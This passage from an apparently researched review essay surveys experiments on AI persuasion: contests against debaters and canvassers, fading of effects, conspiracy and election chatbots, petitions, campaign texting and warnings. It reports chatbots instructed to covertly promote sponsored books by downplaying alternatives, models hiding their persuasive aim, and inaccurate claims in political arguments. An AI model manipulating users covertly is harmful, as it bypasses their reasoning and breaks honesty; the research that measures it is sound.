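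Tom Stafford, a University of Sheffield psychologist quoted in Techdirt, finds the volume explanation reassuring. If AI persuades people by giving them facts, then people are responding to evidence, and what anyone can talk them into depends on "what can reasonably be claimed about reality". But not all the claims in these experiments were true. Some models were more accurate than the humans, and others were far less accurate. Someone who hears a new claim every 23 seconds can't check many of them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that much human advocacy is also selective or misleading, so whether AI leaves people worse informed depends on what they would have heard instead.

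### Raising real money

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also get people to act. The researchers worked with the fundraising firm AppcoUK and chose Save the Children because AppcoUK's team had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, to Claude Opus 4.6, or to an AI about an unrelated subject, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers again earned £140 an hour and could win prizes. The researchers instructed Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in an earlier study of political action.

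Compared with the control group, Claude raised the share of the bonus that participants donated by 21.3 percentage points, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6. Each point is a penny per person, so Claude brought in about 15p more from each participant than the canvassers did.

The first version of the paper reported effects of 17.2 pence for Claude and 6.4 pence for the canvassers, which is why some summaries describe AI as nearly three times as effective while the revised paper says more than three times. Both versions report the same total number of conversations, so the new figures probably come from a different analysis of the same data. Both ratios are uncertain because they divide by the canvassers' effect, which in the first analysis could have been anywhere from 0 to 12.8 pence. The difference between the two effects is more reliable, and in that analysis it was 10.8 pence, with a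 margin of error from 6.4 to 15.1. Claude persuaded 6 percentage points more people to give something than the canvassers did, and those who gave also gave more.

Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about. The largest differences were in helping people plan when and how they would give, and in building up from small commitments to larger ones, though Claude's instructions mentioned neither. The researchers interpret the ratings as showing that Claude was better across a broad range of techniques, but participants who liked the conversation may have rated it highly on everything, as people often do in surveys. This experiment didn't impose the speed limit either, so it's unclear whether volume explains the result.

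The experiment's obvious weakness is that people were giving away fractions of a pound, which is why Linch says that the paper "overstates its own results substantially". Donors to AppcoUK's earlier campaign gave an average of £36.50 of their own money, while participants in the experiment gave from a bonus they had just received, which is easier to part with. The researchers agree that the stakes were low, and say that AI may perform differently when people decide on large or recurring donations, or how to vote. The experiment does show that AI's lead isn't limited to questionnaire answers.

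### The effect months later

In September 2026, four to eleven months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable.

About 15% of the original effect remained in the follow-up survey months later. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and the people who answered it may differ from those who didn't, but these limitations are unlikely to explain all of such a large fall. If the debaters' effect faded at the same rate, AI's lead of 4.6 points over them would have shrunk to about 0.7, which is too small to matter much and very difficult to measure.

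The comparison with humans still holds despite the fading, because nobody has shown that champion debaters change people's minds for longer. But the fading does limit how much the AI's advantage matters. A one-day effect may be enough if the AI speaks to someone the day before an election or a purchase, but to change what people believe for longer than that, it would have to keep talking to them. The result supports Barnes' warning about opinions measured right after a conversation. Other experiments have also tested how quickly such effects fade.

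### Typing, strangers and paid volunteers

The June paper was titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and was retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* in November. The new title is more accurate because every conversation in the four experiments was in writing, a limitation already noted in the June version.

The researchers accept that people might be more persuasive by voice, on video or face to face, where rapport counts for more. But they also cite evidence that these formats may not help much. One earlier study found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and another found that adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

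The researchers' own explanation for AI's lead weakens this reply. If AI wins by delivering more information, then typing puts people at a disadvantage by limiting how much they can say. The debaters typed 51 words every 92 seconds, or 33 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. People speak at about 150 words a minute. In a spoken debate, the human could convey several times as much, while the AI would have to slow down to a pace a listener can follow. The studies of video and listening don't address this, since they concern what a face, a voice or a good listener adds. AI might well keep a lead in speech, because it would still have more facts at hand, but these experiments give little reason to expect as large a lead.

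The technology for a spoken test already exists. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI callers debated politics by phone with 4,300 American adults. Callers with male and female voices were about equally persuasive. The study compared only AI voices, however, and the important test would have human experts make some of the calls.

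The experiments also disabled pasting, so the human persuaders had to type everything during the conversation. This kept them from copying answers from a chatbot, but it also kept them from using paragraphs prepared in advance, which a real campaign would give its staff. Debaters with a file of well-researched replies could have delivered far more information per minute. The speed-limit result suggests this would have closed some of the gap.

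Everyone in the study was also talking to a stranger, so it didn't test how AI compares with a friend or partner. This limitation matters less for the comparison with canvassers, whose job is to persuade strangers. Participants rated AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, although the canvassers could show empathy only by typing.

Finally, the researchers paid participants for their attention. This helped both the AI and the humans, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to obtain outside a paid survey. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. People might also learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as coming from AI, but the researchers point to a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make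 them less persuasive.

### Does an advantage in volume count as superhuman?

AI met the hardest standard an experiment can test when it beat champion debaters. Tadepalli writes that "on paper" the leading AI models are superhuman at persuasion. On this view, it doesn't matter that the advantage comes from speed and knowledge. Chess programs also win partly by examining far more positions than a person can, and nobody says they must calculate at human speed for their victories to count. Clark calls the limits on the AI "artificial constraints", and nobody who uses AI to persuade people has any reason to impose them. Whatever the cause, the person talking to the AI changes their mind by 13 points instead of 8.

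Linch reaches the opposite answer, arguing that "persuasion" should include building relationships, holding the attention of a mass audience and creating new ideologies, as well as changing someone's mind in a conversation. Linch reserves "genuinely superhuman" for a system that is meaningfully better, in several important ways, than the best human persuaders, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion. On this broader definition, Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between a typical person and a typical professional. The experimental evidence suggests AI is at the top of that range or above it, but Linch gives more weight to how little influence AI seems to have had outside experiments.

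The speed limit gives this side its best evidence. At 51 words a message, the AI lost its lead and only tied. It should have kept some of that lead if it understood people better than any human does or had found arguments that no human had thought of. A champion debater who could type and recall facts several times faster might do just as well as the AI, so the AI looks more like a very fast expert than a new kind of persuader.

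The chess comparison seems right for the task the researchers set, which was to change someone's mind in a typed conversation of about 15 minutes. Speed is part of skill at that task, and AI is superhuman at it in the sense that it beat the best experts tested. Showing that AI is superhuman at persuasion more generally would require it to beat people like these debaters out loud, where both sides can deliver words at about the same rate, or in writing with no more words than they use.

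## Do the effects last, and do they change what people do?

Most of the experiments that compared AI with human persuaders measured persuasion by the listener's answers a few minutes after the conversation. Voting, buying something or donating takes more time or money than choosing a number on a 0–100 scale, and it usually happens later, after other things have influenced the person.

Even a lasting change of opinion may not change a decision. A voter whose preference for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 on a 100-point scale still votes for the other one. If voters were spread evenly along that scale and a chatbot moved everyone in the lower half up by 4 points, only the 4% of voters between 46 and 50 would cross the midpoint. In a polarised electorate, fewer people start near the midpoint, so the same shift would change fewer votes. AI did change many people's positions when Hackenburg and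 colleagues compared it with human experts. Of those who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. But none of these people had to give up a party or a candidate.

Opinions and actions can also have different causes. Someone may admire a charity but never get round to giving, or may give because a person asked nicely. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, cite earlier research outside AI in which effects on attitudes did not always match effects on behaviour.

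### Conspiracy beliefs two months later

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best evidence that an AI can change a belief for more than a few weeks. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing, along with their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The researchers left anyone who gave a rating below 50 out of the analysis.

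Participants then had a three-round conversation with the same model, knowing it was an AI. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average. For 60% of participants, the model was given their reasons and their rating and told to talk them out of the theory. The other 40%, the control group, discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred dogs or cats.

Belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first of two experiments, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Both were falls of roughly 20% from where people started. In the first experiment, 27% of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world.

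The researchers questioned participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. Average belief hardly moved in the two months after the conversation, with an estimated change of 0.03 points and a margin of error of about 2.3 points. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also fell, by about 3 points, and most of that fall remained after two months.

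*Science*, which published the paper, flagged it in June 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the published analysis had not applied the screening rules as the paper described, and that a mistake in merging code had put stray rows into the public dataset. At the end of September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, which reduce the sample from 2,190 people to 2,094, of whom 2,044 rated their belief both before and after. The corrected data still show the fall of about 20% and its persistence at two months. The detailed figures above come from the original analysis, so the corrected ones may differ slightly.

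Other researchers have also repeated the main result. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found a similar effect on a narrower set of theories in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, although Costello, Pennycook and Rand were co-authors. So the data errors are a poor reason to doubt that the conversations work.

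A bigger limitation, for the question of superhuman persuasion, is that the experiments didn't compare the AI with a human persuader. They show that an AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories, but a well-informed person with the same eight minutes might have done as well. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a later experiment in which the AI worked equally well whether participants thought it was a machine or a person. This suggests that its arguments were what persuaded people, but it doesn't show whether a person could have argued as well, because an AI wrote the arguments in both cases. Few people could answer a stranger's particular evidence about the Kennedy assassination without preparation, so it would be surprising if ordinary people matched the AI at this, though historians of the subject might.

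Costello and colleagues measured only what people said they intended to do. After the conversation, people were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted the conspiracy theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not fall significantly, perhaps because few had intended to join one before.

### Three elections

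Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied a real choice that people were about to make, in experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for a randomly assigned candidate, and then rated their preference again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be respectful and rely on facts, and told it which candidate the participant preferred. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

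The American experiment had 2,306 participants. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, Czarnek said in *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* (Science in Poland). Some accounts give the second figure as 1.5. Chatbots moved the other side's voters by about 10 points in Canada, with more than 1,500 participants, and in Poland, with more than 2,100. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate became only slightly more supportive.

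In a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics, chatbots shifted opinions by roughly 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, so Americans are not simply harder to persuade. A chatbot has more to tell people about a drug law than about Trump, because he was on the ballot for the third time in 2024 and most voters had probably heard every argument about him already.

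Citing facts made the chatbots more persuasive here, as it did in the experiments on policy. When Lin and colleagues stopped the chatbots from citing facts and data, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Some of the chatbots' factual claims were wrong, and in all three countries the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the 3.9-point shift was about four times the average effect of the political advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020, which means the average advertisement moved people about one point. But the conversation took roughly six minutes and a typical television advertisement takes 30 seconds, so the advertisement moved people further per minute. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Scientific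 American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

None of these numbers measures actual votes. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand said that about one in 25 participants in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported changing how they intended to vote. The participants had just spent several minutes hearing one side, and they would hear from the other side before election day. Because ballots are secret, researchers can't look up how each participant voted. They could offer the chatbot to people in randomly chosen precincts and compare the official results with those elsewhere, but that would take far more people and would interfere in an election.

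### Why do some changes last longer?

News Central TV reports that about a third of the effect in the American experiment remained after a little over a month. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found a similar result on British issues, but the result on conspiracy theories was very different.

| Study | Topic | Persuader | Delay | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | A conspiracy theory the person believed | GPT-4 Turbo | 2 months | About 100% |
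| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | US presidential candidates | Several models | Over a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British political issues | GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policy issues | Six models | 5–10 months | 14% |
| The same experiments | The same issues | Humans | 5–10 months | 5% (too small to detect) |

Some of the spread comes from differences in the delays. The 14% is also a rough figure, because the margin of error on the remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the original 12.9 points.

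Most of the effect on opinions seems to disappear early, while a small part lasts. In the 2025 experiment, people lost about 60% of the effect in the first month. If they kept losing it at that rate, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, far less than the 14% measured in the other experiment. However, the two experiments used different models and issues.

Conspiracy beliefs stayed down for two months, while political opinions lost most of their shift in one. The time between conversation and follow-up can't explain this difference, and the older GPT-4 Turbo probably wasn't especially good at producing lasting changes. Costello and colleagues attribute the durability to how people thought about the issue, because those who weigh evidence carefully tend to keep their new view, while a shift based on emotion or trust in the speaker wears off. But the chatbots in the political experiments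 also relied on evidence, and their effects still faded.

The topic is a more promising explanation. A person who learns that jet fuel can weaken steel without melting it has lost one of their reasons to think that explosives brought down the World Trade Center, and may not hear a new one for months. Someone who has come to like a candidate more hears opposing arguments every day, often from friends, and has party loyalties that pull them back toward their earlier view. In later experiments by Costello and colleagues, a second chatbot reversed the first one's effect within minutes, so opposing arguments can erase a shift. To test this explanation properly, researchers would have to use the same model and delay for both kinds of topic, which none of these experiments did.

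A chatbot's effect on people's moral judgements may also last for a while. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that the effect had not faded after two weeks, but only about 50 people took part.

The last row of the table shows that human persuaders kept a smaller share of their effect than AI did, so AI's lead can't be dismissed as the result of information that people soon forget. Hackenburg and colleagues had thought AI's effect might fade faster, because its long, fast messages leave people less time to examine what they read.

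### Petitions and donations

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured actions directly. In September 2025 and March 2026, AI models talked to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. The researchers instructed the models to get each person to sign without revealing this aim. Conversations lasted about seven minutes. To count as having signed, a participant had to open the petition's website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it, and click the button. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling, and had the same chance to sign.

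The conversations raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, participants who had heard the AI's case gave the organisation 8p more from a bonus of between 50p and £4. They also did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that earned money for the organisation, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty. At the end, participants could redirect the money they had raised to another charity, and those who had heard the AI's case were 11.3 points more likely to leave it with the organisation.

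These are large effects for a short conversation. The researchers reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions, including some with face-to-face canvassing, and found that their effects were often smaller. The comparison is loose because the petitions and the people differed. The researchers' own experiments included no human persuaders, so the better evidence that AI can beat people at getting others to act is still the contest in which Claude raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did.

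In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models eight strategies, and all eight increased signing. The most effective one let the model choose freely from the others and combine them, and it raised signing by 23.7 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones raised it by 20.6. Giving facts about the issue had the smallest effect, 16.2 points, although it was among the best strategies for changing opinions. In both experiments, the versions of the AI that people felt they had learned most from also changed opinions most, but they did not collect more signatures.

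The researchers found no correlation between how far a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it won. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These figures compare versions of the AI, so they don't show that the individuals whose minds changed failed to act. With so few data points, the true correlation could also be as high as about 0.5 in the first experiment and almost 0.8 in the second. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they won, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

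The result for facts is stronger evidence that effects on opinion and action can differ, because the researchers had planned that test before the second experiment and its result agreed with the first experiment. In a further analysis, which they had not planned, opinions moved mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. This may explain the difference. Campaigners call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting existing supporters to act mobilisation. Much of the AI's success with petitions was therefore mobilisation, and it may have needed to change very few minds.

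This weakens the case that the most persuasive AI in a survey would also be the most effective in a campaign. Still, signing a petition is very different from voting. The participants were at a screen, were being paid for their time, and received the request just as the conversation ended. The researchers call the actions relatively low-cost.

### Choosing a book

Shopping gives an AI a different kind of opportunity to persuade, because the customer has come for advice and has to choose something. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied 2,012 American e-book readers who chose a book from a real catalogue, expecting to receive it. Software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

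| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People who chose at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing it to promote certain books nearly tripled the rate compared with search. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce that rate. In the last column, anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. Most people noticed none, and only 22% of those who talked to the openly promotional chatbot reported any.

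The chatbots rarely invented anything. They praised the sponsored books so consistently that praise couldn't explain who chose them. In the conversations that ended in a sponsored choice, the chatbot had added more caveats about the other books or described them more flatly. Checking each sentence for falsehoods would rarely have exposed this. This steering comes close to manipulation, defined as getting round people's reasoning, because customers took the chatbot for an impartial adviser.

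It is less clear whether the chatbots changed what people wanted. After choosing, participants could swap the book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably about as good as the rest, and most people preferred a dollar to any of them. In a pilot, nearly everyone took the money when the offer was $2. This suggests that participants cared little about which book they got, which would have made them easy to steer. When the researchers revealed which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had used a promotional chatbot and hardly changed among those who had used search.

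The experiment had no human salesperson, nobody spent their own money, and it covered only one shopping trip. Over repeated trips, customers might stop trusting the chatbot if they noticed the steering, or come to rely on it if they didn't. Fading matters less for a purchase than for a vote, since a customer can pay before the effect wears off.

### Which part of the prediction can surveys test?

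Attitude studies can test the first of the three claims in Altman's 2023 post, that AI will persuade better than humans can, but only if human persuaders argue the same issues with similar listeners. The experiments on conspiracy theories, elections, petitions and books had no human persuaders, so even their largest effects are not evidence that AI persuades better than humans. Attitude studies cannot test the second claim, that superhuman persuasion would come before general intelligence.

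Surveys of opinion also can't measure the "strange outcomes," because those would consist of things people did. A survey exaggerates the consequences of AI persuasion if opinions drift back before people decide, as most political opinions in these experiments did. It can also miss consequences. An AI that changed nobody's opinion of the candidates could still tip a close election by getting enough of one side's supporters to vote, and a questionnaire about the candidates would show no effect.

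## Does AI persuade people who have not agreed to be persuaded?

Most people in persuasion experiments know they are there to discuss an issue, and researchers pay them to stay for the conversation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that arrangement. The study randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups, all of which used a chatbot for eight weeks. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second, a control group, used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

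| What people had | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, the covert chatbot moved people by less than one point over eight weeks, while the single open conversation moved them by nine. Nine points is close to what other experiments have found, so these participants' views on this policy do not seem to have been unusually hard to change.

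The covert effect could be zero or as high as 0.12 standard deviations, which is a third of the effect of one open conversation. This range assumes three groups of equal size, with about 1,050 people in each, which would give a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations on the difference between two groups. The margin would be smaller if the analysis used people's earlier opinions.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Kalla's study is the most direct evidence so far on political opinions. The participants had agreed to use a chatbot for a study, but they used it for their own purposes, as people do at home.

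### Why did the covert chatbot do so little?

If 9% of the people in the covert group discussed the policy once and shifted as much as they would have in an open conversation, and the rest never discussed it, the average shift would be 0.09 × 0.36, or 0.032 standard deviations. That is almost exactly what Kalla measured, and it would be low because the policy rarely came up. The same average could also arise if everyone brought up the policy several times but the chatbot's arguments, slipped into answers about something else, hardly moved anyone.

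If the subject rarely arose, a covert chatbot could change people's views much more on an issue they ask about every day, or by raising the subject itself. If the arguments were weak whenever they appeared, more opportunities would increase the effect only a little. The averages fit both explanations. Comparing people who raised the policy with those who didn't would not show which is right, because people who bring up an economic policy unprompted probably care about it more.

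Timing may also explain part of the gap. The open conversation came at the end, whereas a participant could have met the covert arguments in the second week and had six weeks to forget them. In an earlier experiment on British politics, about 60% of the effect had faded after a month. Fading alone can't explain a tenfold difference, though, especially if some of the covert arguments came late.

The experiment also tested only one policy and one custom-built chatbot. People may rarely need a chatbot's help with politics. The chatbots that secretly promoted certain books did sway customers who had not agreed to be persuaded, but those customers had come to choose a book, and few had an opinion to defend. Kalla's result is therefore a poor guide to purchases, and perhaps to medical or financial decisions, where people ask for advice and then act on it.

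Kalla compared the covert chatbot with an ordinary one, so the experiment could not detect any influence that ordinary chatbots have on their users, which would have been present in both groups. If the unmodified chatbot had moved everyone two points towards free trade over the eight weeks, the comparison would not have shown it. Altman worried about this sort of accidental persuasion in 2025, and measuring it would require a group with no chatbot.

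### How many people would have the conversation?

A campaign that wants to persuade voters openly has to get them to talk to it. The number of minds it changes is roughly

people reached × share who reply × effect per conversation

Researchers have measured the last term carefully. The middle term, the share of people who reply, is close to 100% in paid experiments and much lower elsewhere.

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used language models to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia. Parsi is "pretty against AI" but adopted the chatbots as another way to make people feel heard. Campaigns give these systems approved material and instructions for engaging voters. A system can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what people care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds.

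Most voters don't answer. Tadepalli cites the CBS report for one campaign's figure, which is that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded at all. For the effect per conversation, we can borrow from the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which about one participant in 25 reported a change in how they intended to vote. If a campaign texts 100,000 voters, then

100,000 × 0.017 × 0.04 = 68

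so 68 people change their intention, at least on the day. Everyone else texted is unaffected, so an effect of 13 points among those who reply becomes an average of about 0.2 points across the whole list.

虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature that *Science* ran that August, reports that an even smaller share, 73 of about 8,000 people (0.9%), was willing to talk about politics with an AI. The figure is second-hand, and its meaning depends on who the 8,000 people were, how they were invited and whether they were offered anything. It is similar to the texting figure and so is a useful check on it, but it isn't a general estimate of how many people will talk about politics with an AI.

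| Setting | Share who take part | Conversations per 100,000 people | Changed intentions, at one in 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid experiment | 100% | 100,000 | 4,000 |
| AI campaign texts | 1.7% | 1,700 | 68 |
| Invitation reported from *Science* | 0.9% | 900 | 36 |

The last column assumes that people who answer a text respond to arguments as paid participants do. They may not. Many may be supporters already, in which case the chatbot has few minds to change but might persuade some of them to vote. Others may reply only to say that they want the texts to stop. The conversations could also be shorter, although Tadepalli reports that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli considers this far from powerful. But an hour is a strict threshold, given that a typical conversation in the contests against experts lasted 14 minutes, and by that standard the few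 voters who did reply were quite engaged. (An hour of texting can include long gaps, of course.)

A campaign could double the number of voters it persuades from 68 by making its chatbot twice as persuasive or by getting twice as many people to reply. The chatbot has little room to become more persuasive, because it already outperforms skilled humans and a single conversation can change opinions only so much. But the reply rate could in principle rise almost sixtyfold. If a tenth of voters were happy to talk to it, even a mediocre chatbot would change more minds than a brilliant one that 98% of voters ignored.

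People in the political texting business disagree about whether AI will bring in more replies. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some expect chatbots to revolutionize campaigning because they can answer voters' questions and collect data about their concerns. Others regard political texts as a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve. Aaron Sheeks, whose company Akillion supplies such chatbots, describes them as trained AI employees that can discuss police reform, education or taxes with voters. The data may be more useful to campaigns than the persuasion, since a campaign can use the responses of 1,700 people to write better messages for the other 98,300.

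### Does cheap persuasion make up for low reach?

Software costs much less than canvassers, so a campaign could accept a low reply rate and contact far more people. Zhongren Chen and colleagues examined this in 2025 with a framework that accounts for both the cost of reaching voters and the effect on those who listen. According to Simon, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods.

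At those prices, a campaign that spends $1 million can persuade 10,000 voters by traditional means or between 13,000 and 21,000 by chatbot. That saving is much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating text would suggest, because most of the expense lies in finding people and getting their attention, as Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023.

The estimate is also of little use for predicting how many voters a campaign could persuade before it ran out of people willing to talk. If one conversation in 25 changes a voter's intention, persuading 13,000 voters would take 325,000 conversations. At a reply rate of 1.7%, the campaign would have to text about 19 million people, roughly the population of New York State. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different studies, but few campaigns have 19 million voters to text. A television advertisement may persuade more people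 in total, even if it persuades a smaller share of those it reaches.

The effect per conversation has probably grown since that estimate. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes one of the team's experiments, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some participants talked with the chatbot, which argued for an immigration policy and either posed as a human or identified itself as an AI. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining a personal reason for supporting the policy. The researchers asked for opinions immediately and again five weeks later. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, tested seven systems on 19,145 people and found that the systems outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Stronger models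 should lower the cost per persuaded voter, but they don't get more voters to start a conversation.

Nobody has to pay to reach people who open a chatbot themselves. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information before the midterms, and that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. About half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they use chatbots, and about 42% of those users, or roughly one adult in five, search for information with them. Most of their searches surely aren't about politics, but even a small fraction would amount to more political conversations than any texting campaign could start.

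However, campaigns don't control what those chatbots write. The companies that run them do, and they would have to sway voters deliberately or by mistake. As far as anyone knows, these companies have mostly not tried. Campaigns have the strongest motive to persuade, but they have to compete for the attention that chatbot companies already have.

### Calls, labels and warnings

A phone call might meet less resistance than a text. Researchers at Brigham Young University and Purdue University conducted the study of AI callers that Dolan described, which appeared in *PNAS* in late 2026. According to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the study, software converted the participant's speech into text, GPT-4o composed a reply, and one of 14 synthetic voices with various accents read it out. The caller asked for the participant's view on defence spending or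 on aid for the poor, then gave several arguments for the opposite view. Calls lasted two or three minutes.

On average, people's answers moved towards the caller's position, and moved further on defence than on aid. Women shifted more than men, but sex can't be randomly assigned, so another difference between the groups may explain this. In an exploratory analysis of individual arguments, the researchers also found signs that female voices were slightly less persuasive when they defended positions usually associated with men. The groups were small, and the finding needs repeating.

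The calls are better evidence than typed chats that AI can persuade people in speech, but they are weak evidence about cold calls. Participants had joined a study and knew in advance that they would be dealing with an AI, although the caller did not introduce itself as one. The study did not test the hard part of a real campaign call, which is keeping a stranger on the line for the first ten seconds.

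Knowing what a chatbot is for can also make people harder to persuade, even once they are listening. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants, before they talked to a model, a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may present information selectively, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against the participant's view, or for a randomly assigned side if the participant was near the middle of the scale.

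The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48.1%, with an uncertainty range of 36.8% to 59.5%. The combined estimate of the reduction is only 2.1 points, with 1.8 points in the housing experiment and about 3 in the other. Some participants in the second experiment were also told which side the model would take. This more specific warning worked no better than the general one, which suggests that people mainly needed a reminder that the chatbot might be used to persuade them. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly.

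*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a British experiment with 1,500 people, found much the same when the notice was about the chatbot's persuasive purpose. Its full design separates two messages that are easy to confuse.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group saw a label identifying a chatbot's text as AI-generated, and another was told that the chatbot intended to persuade. The same chatbot then argued with everyone, using the instructions that had worked best in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The paper reports that disclosing the intent made people harder to persuade.

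People who are on guard against persuasion also resist accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A short message saying that the model was biased against the participant's party made its corrections 28% less effective, and participants argued back more. Orchinik and Rand hope to find warnings that make people more discerning instead of more sceptical of everything. Warnings may also become less effective after people have seen them many times. Neither experiment could test this, because participants read the warning just before a single conversation.

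Warnings are unlikely to explain much of the gap between experiments and ordinary life. Kalla's participants knew that the open conversation was meant to persuade them, and it still moved them ten times as far as the covert chatbot did.

### Influence that nobody ordered

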